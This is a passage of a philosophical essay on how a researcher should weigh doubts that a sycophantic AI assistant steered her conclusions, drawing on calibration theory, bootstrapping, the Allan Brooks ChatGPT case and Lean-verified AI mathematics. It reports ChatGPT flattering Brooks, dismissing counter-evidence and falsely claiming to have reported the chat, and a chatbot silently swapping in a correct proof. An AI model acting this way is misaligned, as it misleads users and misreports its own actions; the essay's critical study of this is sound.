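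If both requirements are genuine, something else has to determine which one she should follow. Christensen says she should lower her confidence, but that is hard to derive from the two requirements alone. His account does capture what the epidemiologist would lose in a false alarm. If she read the trials well and the assistant never affected her, she gives up a belief that her evidence supports by backing down.

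She should still lower her confidence, because she can't deliberately follow the alternatives. A rule that people with sound judgement should stay confident is no use to someone trying to find out whether her judgement is sound.

### Roush's calibration curve

Sherrilyn Roush offers a more flexible way to turn doubts about reliability into a number. She describes a person's reliability with a curve:

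PR(*q* | P(*q*) = *x*) = *y*

Here P(*q*) is the person's credence in a claim *q*, and PR is the objective probability. In words, when her credence in *q* is *x*, the probability that *q* is true is *y*. If she is perfectly calibrated, *y* always equals *x*. If only 60% of the claims the epidemiologist is 90% confident in turn out to be true, then *y* is 0.6 at *x* = 0.9.

Roush's rule for updating is that someone who learns this about herself should move from *x* to *y*:

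P<sub>new</sub>(*q*) = P<sub>old</sub>(*q* | P<sub>old</sub>(*q*) = *x* and PR(*q* | P<sub>old</sub>(*q*) = *x*) = *y*) = *y*

She derives it from the laws of probability, conditionalization, and the Principal Principle. Conditionalization means that when a person learns something, her new credence in a claim should equal her earlier credence in it on the supposition that what she has learned is true. Under the Principal Principle, her credence in a claim should match what she takes to be its objective chance. If I know that a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, I should be 60% confident that it will.

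Unlike guess calibration, Roush's rule lets the first-order evidence affect the final credence. The epidemiologist's reading of the trials determines *x*, and the correction may be large at 0.9 and small at 0.7. The rule can also raise her confidence if she turns out to have been too cautious. Ana could follow it because she would start from the credence she actually has and wouldn't need to know what the evidence supports.

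But according to the encyclopedia's entry on self-doubt, nobody could gather enough evidence in a lifetime to be certain of her curve for a particular claim. The epidemiologist has too few settled claims to check herself against, so she has to estimate *y* from what she knows about the assistant.

### Working out a number

Assume that before she used the assistant, her evidence gave the drug a 50% chance of working. Her suspicion made the drug worth studying but didn't make it more likely than not to work. There is a 50% chance that the assistant steered her, and if it did, she would have concluded that the drug works whether or not it does. If it didn't, she had a 90% chance of concluding that the drug works if it does, and a 10% chance if it doesn't.

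Suppose 400 researchers are in her position, each with a hunch about a different drug. Half of the drugs work. The assistant steers half of the researchers, regardless of whether their drugs work.

| | Concluded in favour | Drug works |
|---|---|---|
| Steered | 200 | 100 |
| Not steered | 100 | 90 |
| Total | 300 | 190 |

The epidemiologist knows that she is one of the 300 who concluded in favour. 190 of them are right, so her credence that the drug works should be 190/300, or about 0.63.

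Her confidence should be about 0.63. If she was steered, her conclusion would not be evidence either way and she should be at 0.5, whereas she should be at 0.9 if she wasn't. The chance of steering was 50% before she reached her conclusion, but steered researchers always conclude in favour, while the others do so only half the time, so her favourable conclusion is evidence that she was steered. Of the 300 researchers who concluded in favour, 200 were steered. The chance that she was steered is therefore two in three, and her confidence should be (2/3 × 0.5) + (1/3 × 0.9) = 0.63. Many people would expect 0.70, which is the average if the chance of steering is left at 50%.

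The 0.70 figure is the share of all 400 researchers who are right. Those 400 include the 100 who concluded against their drug, 90 of them correctly. A calibrationist who matched her confidence to the general reliability of research like hers would therefore settle on 0.70 whichever conclusion she had reached. That would be too high for the epidemiologist and too low for a colleague who had started with the same hunch but concluded against her drug. The colleague could be 90% confident, because in this example a steered researcher never reaches an unfavourable conclusion. The epidemiologist can avoid this mistake with Roush's curve if she estimates it for the claim that the drug works, rather than for her conclusions in general.

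In *The Fallacy of Calibrationism*, Isaacs (2021) makes the related criticism that calibrationism relies on the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how likely something was to begin with. The starting probability makes a big difference here. If only one in five of the 400 drugs worked, 252 researchers would conclude in favour and only 76 of them would be right, so the epidemiologist's credence should be about 0.30. If instead she had already reached a credence of two in three by reading a good trial before she ever used the assistant, her credence should now be about 0.78.

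These calculations treat her conclusion like a reading from an instrument that may be faulty. Schoenfield examines this approach in a recent draft, *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*. Someone who is 80% confident that a wall is red, looks at it, and then learns that her colour vision is no better than chance should go back to 80%. People who learn that an instrument is useless should return to the confidence they had before using it, which may not be 50%.

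Schoenfield also finds that the approach fails when the instrument is supposed to show what the evidence makes it rational to believe. To treat her judgement as such a reading, Aisha would have to begin undecided about what the dials support. The dials would then make it rational to be confident only when combined with her judgement, and alone they would support neither answer. But her judgement was that the dials alone support one. The epidemiologist can avoid this problem by treating her conclusion as a sign of whether the drug works, rather than of what her evidence supports. She then ignores everything in the trials and relies only on the fact that she came out in favour.

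### Where the chance of steering comes from

If *s* is the chance of steering before she takes her conclusion into account, and the other assumptions stay the same, her credence should be (0.9 + 0.1*s*) / (1 + *s*). The results for several values are:

| Chance of steering beforehand | Chance of steering, given that she concluded in favour | Her credence that the drug works |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.90 |
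| 10% | 18% | 0.83 |
| 25% | 40% | 0.74 |
| 50% | 67% | 0.63 |
| 75% | 86% | 0.56 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.50 |

Her credence that the drug works falls fastest when she first begins to suspect steering. Raising the probability of steering from zero to 10% lowers her credence by seven points, about as much as raising it from 75% to 100%. But her credence never falls below 0.5, because even if the AI steered her towards her hunch, her conclusion would at worst be no evidence either way.

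The provider is the obvious source for *s*, since it may be able to count how many accounts received the faulty version and for how long. She would need to ask which users the figure covers. If half of *all* accounts like hers were steered, the answer is 0.63. If the figure instead means that half of the users who ended up agreeing with their own hunches were steered, it already accounts for her conclusion, and the answer is 0.70.

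If the provider can't tell her, someone could test the assistant on medical questions that large trials have since settled. They would ask it each question twice, once hinting that the treatment works and once hinting that it doesn't, and count how often the hint changed its conclusion. The test would have to use the version she used, which the provider may have withdrawn. Published rates of sycophancy would be less useful, because they measure how often a model agrees with its user, not how often that agreement changes a study's conclusion.

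Such a test could also show how strong the steering is. The calculation assumes that a steered researcher always concludes that the drug works, which is probably too pessimistic. If she would conclude this 95% of the time when the drug works and 60% of the time when it doesn't, a 50% chance of steering would reduce her confidence in the drug to about 0.73. The figures of 0.9 and 0.1 for unsteered researchers could come from comparing older epidemiological studies, done without an assistant, with the trials that later tested the same claims.

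She may only be able to estimate the chance of steering as a range. If she thinks it is equally likely to be 25% or 75%, her overall chance of having been steered is 50%, so her credence should still be 0.63. She shouldn't average the two credences in the table, which would give her 0.65.

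## Can she check her judgement by using her judgement?

The epidemiologist calculated a credence of about 0.63, but she had estimated every input herself, and the assistant may have affected those estimates too. Some ways of checking her judgement are useless because they would give much the same result however bad her judgement was, but others can work, provided she doubts only part of what she thinks.

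### The driver and the fuel gauge

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel imagined a driver called Roxanne, who trusts her fuel gauge although she has never checked it. When it reads full, she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge was right. After doing this many times with different readings, she decides that a gauge with a perfect record must be reliable. But she would have got the same record from a broken gauge, because she never looked in the tank. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, which means using a source's own outputs to certify that it is reliable.

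Vogel used the case against reliabilism, roughly the theory that a true belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it. Stewart Cohen argued that the problem also arises for any other theory that lets people learn from a source before they have reason to think it reliable. Such theories are hard to give up, since children learn a great deal by looking before they have any opinion about whether eyesight is reliable. Most philosophers therefore agree that Roxanne's reasoning goes wrong but disagree about where.

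The epidemiologist would be doing something similar if she reread her old conclusions and found them convincing, although her review, unlike Roxanne's, could go badly. Suppose she would find the case for the drug convincing 80% of the time if her judgement is sound, and 95% of the time if the assistant has tilted it towards the drug. If she initially considers sound and tilted judgement equally likely, finding the case convincing should *lower* her confidence in her judgement from 50% to about 46%. Finding a serious flaw in the case should raise that confidence to 80%, although she will have less confidence in the drug.

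She could also bootstrap by comparing herself with someone else. Say she and the rival who thinks the drug useless disagree about ten studies, and she marks the rival wrong on all ten. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) considers it absurd to conclude from such disagreements that one is the better judge, merely by assuming that the other person made most of the mistakes. The rival could use the same method to reach the opposite conclusion.

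William Alston called this kind of reasoning epistemically circular. Roxanne has to rely on the gauge to accept her premises, even though her conclusion isn't one of them. Alston thought people can't avoid this with their most basic sources of belief, because any test of memory, for example, requires them to remember the earlier results. He also argued that a circular argument of this kind can justify its conclusion if the source really is reliable. But a believer in crystal balls could use a crystal ball to confirm its own predictions, and the epidemiologist already has a reason to doubt her judgement.

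### Asking the assistant

The epidemiologist might instead ask the assistant whether it steered her. Allan Brooks, whose case Chandra and colleagues mention, put similar questions to ChatGPT. Brooks was a 47-year-old recruiter living near Toronto, and his supposed discovery grew out of a question about pi in May 2025. Over three weeks and 300 hours of conversation, he became convinced that the discovery could break the encryption that protects banks and governments. According to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of the original New York Times report, he asked the chatbot for a reality check more than 50 times during those conversations, and it reassured him every time.

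Some of his questions were good. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that on 13 May he asked ChatGPT whether it was stuck in a "role-playing loop" and whether the discovery existed only within their conversation. ChatGPT answered no, then gave several paragraphs of defence.

This answer was worthless because Brooks would probably have got it whether or not the mathematics worked. A chatbot uses the conversation so far to compose its next reply, and by then the conversation was a story about a genius and his discovery. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, calls chatbots "improv machines". ChatGPT also supplied explanations for any evidence against the discovery. When security experts ignored Brooks's messages, ChatGPT told him it was because his findings were so serious. When his brother told him to snap out of it, ChatGPT gave him a list of reasons why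 he wasn't having delusions of grandeur.

Brooks got a useful answer from another chatbot, Google's Gemini, but not the first time he tried. Milton reports that Brooks's first questions were leading, and Gemini replied that he would be a modern-day Einstein if the theory were viable. On 24 May he opened a new chat and asked, as a neutral hypothetical, how likely such a discovery was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at close to 0%. After spending half an hour passing messages between the two chatbots, Brooks no longer believed in the discovery.

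The new chat and the neutral question probably mattered more than the change of chatbot. When the New York Times reporters gave parts of the original conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4, both responded much as ChatGPT had, though the reporters included fewer than 20 messages each time and these models are now old. The epidemiologist could ask a neutral question about her drug in a new chat. She would have to make sure that the assistant wasn't using information from her earlier chats, as ChatGPT and some other assistants can.

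The epidemiologist shouldn't rely on a confession from her assistant either, because a sycophantic one will also agree with her if she accuses it of steering her. After Brooks turned against ChatGPT, he got apologies, a document called a "gaslighting log" and several false assurances that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes how Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, knew that ChatGPT hadn't had this ability but found the claim so convincing that he asked the company whether something had changed.

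Her chat logs are better evidence than anything the assistant now produces about them. Adler ran OpenAI's safety tools on one of Brooks's conversations, which had more than 200 messages, and found unwavering agreement with Brooks in 86% of the replies.

Unlike Brooks, who couldn't judge the mathematics himself, the epidemiologist has the expertise to assess work in her field. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, saw red flags in the way Brooks's material mixed precise technical terms with looser meanings of the same words. But Tao hadn't spent three weeks helping to write it, and the epidemiologist can't read her own papers with the same distance.

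### Can she believe that she is a bad judge?

If the epidemiologist can't show that her judgement is sound, she might conclude that it is bad. *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid* (Egan and Elga, 2005) distinguishes two ways a faculty can be bad. An unreliable faculty doesn't track the truth well, like a compass whose needle spins at random. An anti-reliable one tends to be wrong, like a compass that points south. Someone who knows that her compass points south can still find north by walking the other way.

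A sycophantic assistant agrees with what its user already believes, whether or not that belief is true. The epidemiologist therefore can't correct for its influence by reversing her conclusion and deciding that the drug doesn't work.

Egan and Elga also show that nobody who knows her own beliefs can coherently think she is an anti-expert. An anti-expert about a claim either believes it when it is false or fails to believe it when it is true. Suppose the epidemiologist knows that she believes the drug works. If she also thinks she is an anti-expert about this claim, she has to conclude that the drug doesn't work, which contradicts her belief. If she knows that she doesn't believe it works, thinking she is an anti-expert commits her to the claim that it does.

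Something similar is true of credences. If she is 90% confident that the drug works, she has to give a 10% chance to its not working. She can't stay 90% confident and also think there is a 37% chance that she is wrong about the drug.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if she can't think she is a bad judge now, it is hard to see how self-doubt could ever give her a reason to change her mind. Egan and Elga answer that she can believe she *has been* a bad judge. The encyclopedia replies that a past fault in her judgement gives her no reason to revise her beliefs now.

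But she believes in the drug today largely because of what she concluded over the past eighteen months. If she was a bad judge then, today's belief loses much of its support. This answer works less well if she reviews all the evidence again this afternoon and reaches the same conclusion, because then she has to doubt that judgement too. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, goes further and argues that real people can sometimes be more rational if they believe they are anti-experts.

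### How much should she doubt at once?

Socrates was sure that he didn't know what virtue was, but he trusted his ability to reason about it and was confident that it benefited the soul. He could therefore question people in Athens and judge their answers. Descartes tried to get rid of all his beliefs at once by doubting the faculties that produced them, including his senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats both kinds of doubt as coherent, but only Socrates kept the abilities he needed for his search. Like him, the epidemiologist needs to limit her doubt to some of her beliefs so that she can still rely on her reasoning to examine them.

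Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, discusses Fred, whose parents tossed a coin to choose between a liberal and a conservative neighbourhood. Fred realises that he would have had quite different politics if the coin had landed the other way. Elga argues that someone like Fred would have no ground for thinking himself unreliable if he doubted everything. To conclude that his upbringing had misled him, Fred would have to rely on something he still believed about politics, evidence or people.

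One could object that this gets things backwards, because someone would have reason to worry if an assistant had shaped her views about a single drug, but not if it had shaped her whole mind. This is a good objection if we take Elga's argument as reassurance. But someone who has no ground for thinking herself unreliable may also have no ground for thinking herself reliable, so total doubt wouldn't entitle her to any confidence.

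Someone deep in a delusion can still judge some things well. Michigan Public (2026) describes a man called James who believed that he had to rescue his chatbot. He was several paragraphs into an article about Brooks when he recognised that the same thing had happened to him. He could make sense of Brooks's conversations even though he had misjudged his own.

The epidemiologist also needs to know which doubts to take seriously. Under Vavova's principle, she should lower her confidence if she has a good independent reason to think she is mistaken, but not just because she lacks proof that she is right. Schoenfield argues in *Deferring to Doubt* that someone trying to reach the truth can't use this or any other rule to decide whether to give in to a doubt.

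Schoenfield treats doubting a belief as setting it aside, along with some others, and seeing whether what remains can support it. Suppose a woman on her way to work worries that she left the stove on. She remembers cleaning it just before she left and would have noticed if it had been on, so she recovers her belief that it's off. A sleepy detective like Sam can't recover his belief this way, because he would have to use the late-night reasoning he is doubting. But someone who sets aside everything she infers from past experience can't recover her belief that the sun will rise tomorrow either, yet she keeps it. Why should the detective give up his belief if someone who doubts the sunrise may keep hers?

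Schoenfield argues that the detective can't answer this from a neutral position, because at any moment he either relies on his reasoning or doesn't. If he still relies on it, it supports his conclusion, and he can say that he was lucky to get the right answer despite being tired. Backing down would seem like deferring to someone with less evidence. If he has already set his reasoning aside, what remains supports giving up the belief, but the same is true of the woman and the sunrise. Schoenfield concludes that giving in to doubt simply happens to people and isn't a result of deliberation.

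The best reply is that a scientist can choose her rule in advance. Schoenfield herself imagines an engineer programming a robot to explore Mars. If the engineer knows that the robot calculates badly when its battery is low, she will program it to discard any calculation made in that condition, but not everything it knows about Earth. By aiming at the truth, she has separated the doubts to heed from the doubts to ignore. A scientist could do the same by writing down, before an analysis, what would make her throw away the result.

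Schoenfield could answer that such a rule will look mistaken to the scientist once she has a result she trusts. It probably will, so she has good reason to give a colleague a copy of the rule. The epidemiologist made no such rule eighteen months ago, but she can ask what rule she would now recommend to someone about to study a different drug with the same assistant.

Schoenfield's argument also assumes that ordinary updating on evidence can't explain all of the loss of confidence in cases like the detective's. She admits that this assumption is crucial and not at all obvious. It is least plausible for the epidemiologist's worry about selected studies, because ordinary probability was enough to work out how much less her eight supportive studies should count.

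### Trusting herself without proof

Some philosophers think a person is entitled to a basic trust in herself that she hasn't earned by argument. Richard Foley argues that nobody can prove her own faculties reliable without using them, so every inquiry involves some intellectual faith. Keith Lehrer accepts that self-trust supports itself, because a person who accepts that she is trustworthy in what she accepts can count that claim among the things she is trustworthy about. Linda Zagzebski says that people trust their faculties naturally, before they think about it, and that careful reflection gives them reason to continue.

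Lehrer's argument may sound like Roxanne's, and the epidemiologist shouldn't use it to dismiss the provider's message, because a badly steered scientist could say the same thing. Basic self-trust is more convincing as a default, which she can lose for a particular task when she gets evidence that she is bad at it. It explains why she can read the message and reason about it without first proving that she can read and reason.

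She can also trust her faculties without trusting everything she believes. Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, describes how religious beliefs can "slip in through the side-door" when people adopt the dominant views of the community they grew up in. The epidemiologist's feeling that one biological mechanism is obvious may have arisen in much the same way.

Self-trust matters because someone can also harm a person by making her doubt herself. Gaslighting means manipulating someone into distrusting her own memory, perception or sanity. The name comes from *Gaslight*, in which a husband tries to convince his wife that she is going mad. The philosopher Andrew Spear analyses it as an attack on self-trust. The victim's self-doubt may be reasonable, since someone she has grounds to trust keeps telling her that her judgement is failing. The self-doubt itself harms her, even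 before the manipulator uses it to get anything else.

If the epidemiologist gave in to every doubt, she would be easy to manipulate. A company selling a competing drug could use a well-written email to make her abandon a sound result. She could also overreact to an honest warning and withdraw a correct paper, and some patients might then go without a drug that would have helped them.

She has reasons to take this warning seriously. Adler, in a post quoted by Santa Clara University, notes that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them, so a provider's admission of a fault is more credible than its reassurance. The provider also described a specific fault that she can ask other people about, whereas a gaslighter usually wants his victim to feel incompetent in general and to depend on him. Unlike a gaslighter, ChatGPT gave Brooks too much confidence, but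 it also made outside opinions easier to dismiss, for example by telling him that he didn't need his brother to believe it.

### Where she should start

The epidemiologist has reason to doubt her recent conclusions about the drug, and perhaps the standards she used to reach them, but not her ability to count patients or recognise a randomised trial. That gives her quite a lot to work with, but the order in which she checks things matters, because a faulty standard could lead her to approve everything she checks afterwards.

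She should begin with her dated notes and publications from before she had the assistant, because it can't have influenced them. She can't learn from them whether the drug works, and they contain the same hunch she brought to the assistant, but she can see in them what she used to count as good evidence. She may find an old review in which she criticised another team for comparing a drug's users with people who took nothing. If her own new paper makes the same comparison, she has found a change in her standards without relying on how the paper seems to her now. If the change is an improvement, she should be able to give a reason for it that would have persuaded her two years ago.

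Next she should test her skills without the assistant, on problems whose answers other people have already established. If she has become slow to spot faulty code, she should find out before she spends a month checking her own.

She can then go back to the raw observations, such as the prescriptions and diagnoses that doctors recorded for their own purposes. The assistant didn't produce these, although it may have influenced which ones she used. If it also decided which patients had the disease, she should start from the doctors' notes rather than its labels.

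She should wait until then to check her conclusions from the past eighteen months, and start with those that most of the others depend on. Suppose she has twenty conclusions, and sixteen of them depend on the assumption that people who take the drug are otherwise similar to people who don't. If she checks the sixteen one at a time, she may find that each follows from that assumption, and feel more confident after every one. If she checks the assumption first and finds it is false, she knows at once that all sixteen need more work.

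She should write down what she finds at each stage before starting the next. She should leave the finished drafts until last, because nothing else depends on them and the assistant helped make them persuasive.

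## What can be verified without relying on her judgement?

The epidemiologist can reread her old notes and retest her skills, but she still has to notice for herself when something is wrong. Other checks give much the same answer whoever runs them. These are forms of verification, which means checking a finished piece of work against a fixed standard. The table lists parts of scientific work, starting with those that need the least judgement to check:

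| Part of the work | What she can check it against | What still takes judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | The rules of logic | Whether the formal statement says what she meant |
| Computer program | Cases with known answers | Which cases to try |
| Result from raw data | A second run of the same method | Whether the method is any good |
| Forecast | Data nobody has looked at yet | Which forecasts are worth making |
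| Interpretation | Rival explanations | Nearly everything |
| Choice of question | Other questions she could have asked | Nearly everything |

The epidemiologist doesn't write proofs, but mathematicians have gone furthest in having machines check their work, and in 2026 they learned a lot about what people still have to do.

### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people can write mathematics so exactly that a computer can check it. Checking a proof takes four steps:

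1. Someone writes the theorem in Lean, with a definition of every term in it.
2. A person or an AI writes a proof, usually with commands that search for the next steps automatically.
3. Lean expands this into a complete proof that spells out every step.
4. A small program called the kernel goes through the steps. It accepts the proof only if each one follows from the axioms, the definitions and theorems it has already accepted.

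An AI can try thousands of bad arguments without harm, because the kernel rejects them all. A mathematician therefore needs to trust the kernel, but not the AI or her own sense that an argument is convincing. The kernel is small enough for experts to examine closely.

A Lean file can still pass without proving what it seems to prove. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, an explainer by the company noze, describes some of the ways this can happen. The author can add an axiom, and so assume something instead of proving it. The word "sorry" can stand in for a missing proof, and Lean then accepts everything built on it. Some commands hand part of the checking to a larger program outside the kernel. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, so an added one is easy to find.

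A mathematician has to compare the theorem in a Lean file with the one she had in mind, because no command can do this for her. For example, Lean's natural numbers don't include negative numbers, so 2 − 3 comes out as 0. This makes (2 − 3) + 3 = 2 false for natural numbers in Lean, although most readers would take it to be true. Lean gives no warning if she misses such a difference.

### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

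The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians have long wanted to know whether they can break down. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) presents an AI-generated proof that the equations can break down, both as a written paper and in Lean.

In this proof, an outside force drives the fluid, but most people who discuss the problem mean the version without one, as *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI argues that its result still settles the official problem, but the company doesn't intend to claim the prize.

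Anyone can run the Lean proof, so mathematicians had good reason to believe the theorem before they had read the 166-page paper. In September the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News that he didn't think anyone had completely verified it yet, "certainly not on the human side" (*AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*).

A month later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof and the paper don't match. At one point the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. Elsewhere, both the bound and the argument for it differ. The three mathematicians accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. But the Lean code isn't evidence that the paper's argument works.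 OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

Bastounis and colleagues use a school-level example to show how this can happen. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a false proof of this fact, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². (At x = 0 that product is −1, but the expression is 1.) They asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean, and it produced a valid proof that used the correct factors instead. A student who knew only that Lean had accepted the proof would wrongly conclude that her own argument was sound.

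On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. It withdrew three within a day, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated the argument in one and affected two related papers, and the company revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. OpenAI said its own audit found the error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

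In late November, Infobae reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about those without a Lean proof. An independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release did not endorse the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. So independent mathematicians have confirmed much less than OpenAI has published, and for many results the Lean proof is the best evidence so far.

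Even when a Lean proof is valid, experts may disagree about what it proves. In October OpenAI claimed to have solved part of another prize problem, which concerns the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics. Five physicists checked that the Lean code corresponded to the problem, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, as Mint reported in *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code proves only a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the problem specifically excludes. Edward Witten, who helped write that description, called the proof a "very important milestone". Lean's kernel can't settle a disagreement about what the problem requires.

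A similar doubt surrounds a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced the proof on 20 November. He had worked on it with the company's AI model, Claude, and admitted that he didn't yet fully understand Claude's part. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct, but that nobody outside the team had yet reported checking that the formal statement matches the real hypothesis. Another Hindustan Times explainer, *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, reports that specialists had certified the proof. Both articles could be right if the specialists confirmed only that the code passes Lean's check.

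On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem without an external force, but nobody outside their team had checked the solution yet.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The failures would help people judge how capable the model is, but they don't affect whether a proof is valid. The number of attempts matters more in data analysis, because the epidemiologist's result could be the most favourable of many.

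### Testing her code

The epidemiologist can't prove in Lean that the drug works, because that depends on what happens to patients. But she can test her code on invented patients for whom she has set the drug's effect. In one batch the drug halves the risk, and in another it does nothing. If the code reports a benefit in the second batch, it has a fault. Some of the invented patients should stop taking the drug because they feel ill, to check whether the code drops everyone who stops early.

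She should also include some broken records, such as a patient who appears twice or a diagnosis dated before the patient was born. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) cites a study which found that 35% of code written by language models was less robust than human code. More than 90% of the weaknesses came from missing checks for particular conditions. Code like this can run without raising an error and give the wrong number.

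If the assistant wrote the tests as well as the code, it may have overlooked the same problem in both. She could ask a colleague to make up the test patients instead.

The next check is reproduction, which means repeating the same analysis on the same data. She could give the raw prescription and diagnosis records to a programmer who hasn't seen her code, and ask him to follow the methods section of her paper. They should compare the number of patients at every stage as well as the final result. Suppose her paper has 41,200 patients and he gets 44,900. If the missing 3,700 all stopped taking the drug within three months, they have found the fault without judging whether the drug works.

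She could give this job to a different AI, but she shouldn't tell it her result. An AI trying to match her number might change the method until the results agree, much as the chatbot repaired the false proof to get something Lean would accept.

Reproduction can't show whether the method was good. If the methods section describes comparing people who take the drug with people who take nothing, the programmer will make the same comparison.

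### Deciding before she sees the answer

Scientists have several ways to stop their hopes from influencing an analysis. All of them make the researcher commit to something before she knows the result.

She can test a finding on held-out data, which she locks away while choosing her method and then uses only once. Suppose a drug does nothing, and she and the assistant try a hundred independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of showing a false benefit. At least one analysis is over 99% likely to show a benefit. But if she picks one that does and runs it on the held-out patients, the chance of a false benefit is back to 5%.

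The protection weakens if she uses the same patients repeatedly. With twenty different analyses, her chance of at least one false success would be 64%. The held-out data can also leak into the earlier work. Mo describes an evaluation of two AI systems for automated research that found, among other faults, an overlap between the data used to build a method and the data used to test it. Such faults were easy to miss in the finished papers, and the evaluators needed the logs and code to find them. A colleague should therefore keep the held-out records where neither the epidemiologist nor the assistant can open them. If she has no untouched records left after eighteen months, she could write down a forecast and wait for next year's records to test it.

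Her forecast could come true even if the drug doesn't work. If the drug's users tend to be healthier anyway, the held-out data will show the same false benefit. She would learn more by forecasting an outcome for which the two explanations predict different results. For instance, the drug can't prevent broken wrists, but healthier people may fall less often. If the drug's users also have fewer broken wrists, they were probably healthier to begin with. Somebody has to think of that forecast, though, and the assistant may never suggest it.

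Preregistration means depositing a dated plan in a public registry before seeing the results. The plan states the question, the patients, the main outcome and the analysis. The best-known evidence that it helps comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease. Before 2000, when registration was not yet standard, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit in their main outcome. Afterwards, 2 of 25 did. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because other things changed over those years too. For example, better standard care may have made it harder for a new drug to show a benefit.

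A plan that the assistant helped to write may be biased from the start, and preregistering it won't remove the bias. AI also makes it easier to cheat. Agents like those in Miao and colleagues' study work so quickly that a researcher could find an analysis that suits her and preregister it the same day. The epidemiologist has already seen her results, so preregistering the same analysis now would add almost nothing. Preregistering a plan to analyse data from new patients would be much more useful.

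If she has to reuse data she already has, she can use blind analysis, which hides the result until the method is final. A colleague shuffles the column that records who got the disease. The epidemiologist can still see that the drug's users are younger or smoke less, and decide how to allow for it, but she can't see whether her choices make the drug look better. Once she has written down her final method, the colleague restores the real column, and she runs the analysis once and reports whatever comes out.

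Some physicists add a secret number to the result instead of shuffling data. This would protect her less, because if the number stays the same, she can still see which of two analyses gives the larger benefit. With a shuffled column, any benefit the assistant finds is luck and will probably disappear when the colleague restores the data.

Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and Wagenmakers tested analysis blinding with 120 teams who analysed the same data (*Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project*, 2023). Teams that worked on disguised data departed from their plans less often than teams that preregistered, and both methods took about the same time. The study didn't test whether the blinded teams' answers were closer to the truth. Blinding won't help if every method the assistant suggested shares a flaw, or if the epidemiologist remembers which choices favoured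 the drug last time.

She can also write down her own view before she consults the assistant. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists who examined X-rays of dogs with help from an AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, so they were more independent but not necessarily more accurate.

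Writing down her own opinion before she sees the AI's may not protect her for long. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's in every round, and their bias still grew. It does give her a dated record, which she can compare with her opinion a month later. If she keeps the record out of the chat, the assistant can't just agree with it. If she starts now, the first entry will record a view that the assistant may already have shaped.

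### Keeping track of where ideas came from

The epidemiologist may honestly remember being the first to propose comparing the drug's users with people who take nothing. To check whether she was, she needs a timestamped log of every prompt and answer. Mo would also record the model's name and version, its settings and hidden instructions, and links from each conclusion to the data and analyses behind it. If she later corrects a patient list, she can use those links to find which conclusions to recheck.

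The log has to cover all her chats, because many assistants carry summaries from one conversation into the next. Mossel makes the same point about AI discoveries in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026), and argues that people can't judge them without also seeing the failed attempts. He also wants companies to publish their training data in searchable form, because otherwise nobody can tell whether an AI came up with an idea or repeated someone else's. None of the major commercial models has training data published this way. The epidemiologist can therefore find out whether an idea came from her or the assistant, but not where the assistant got it.

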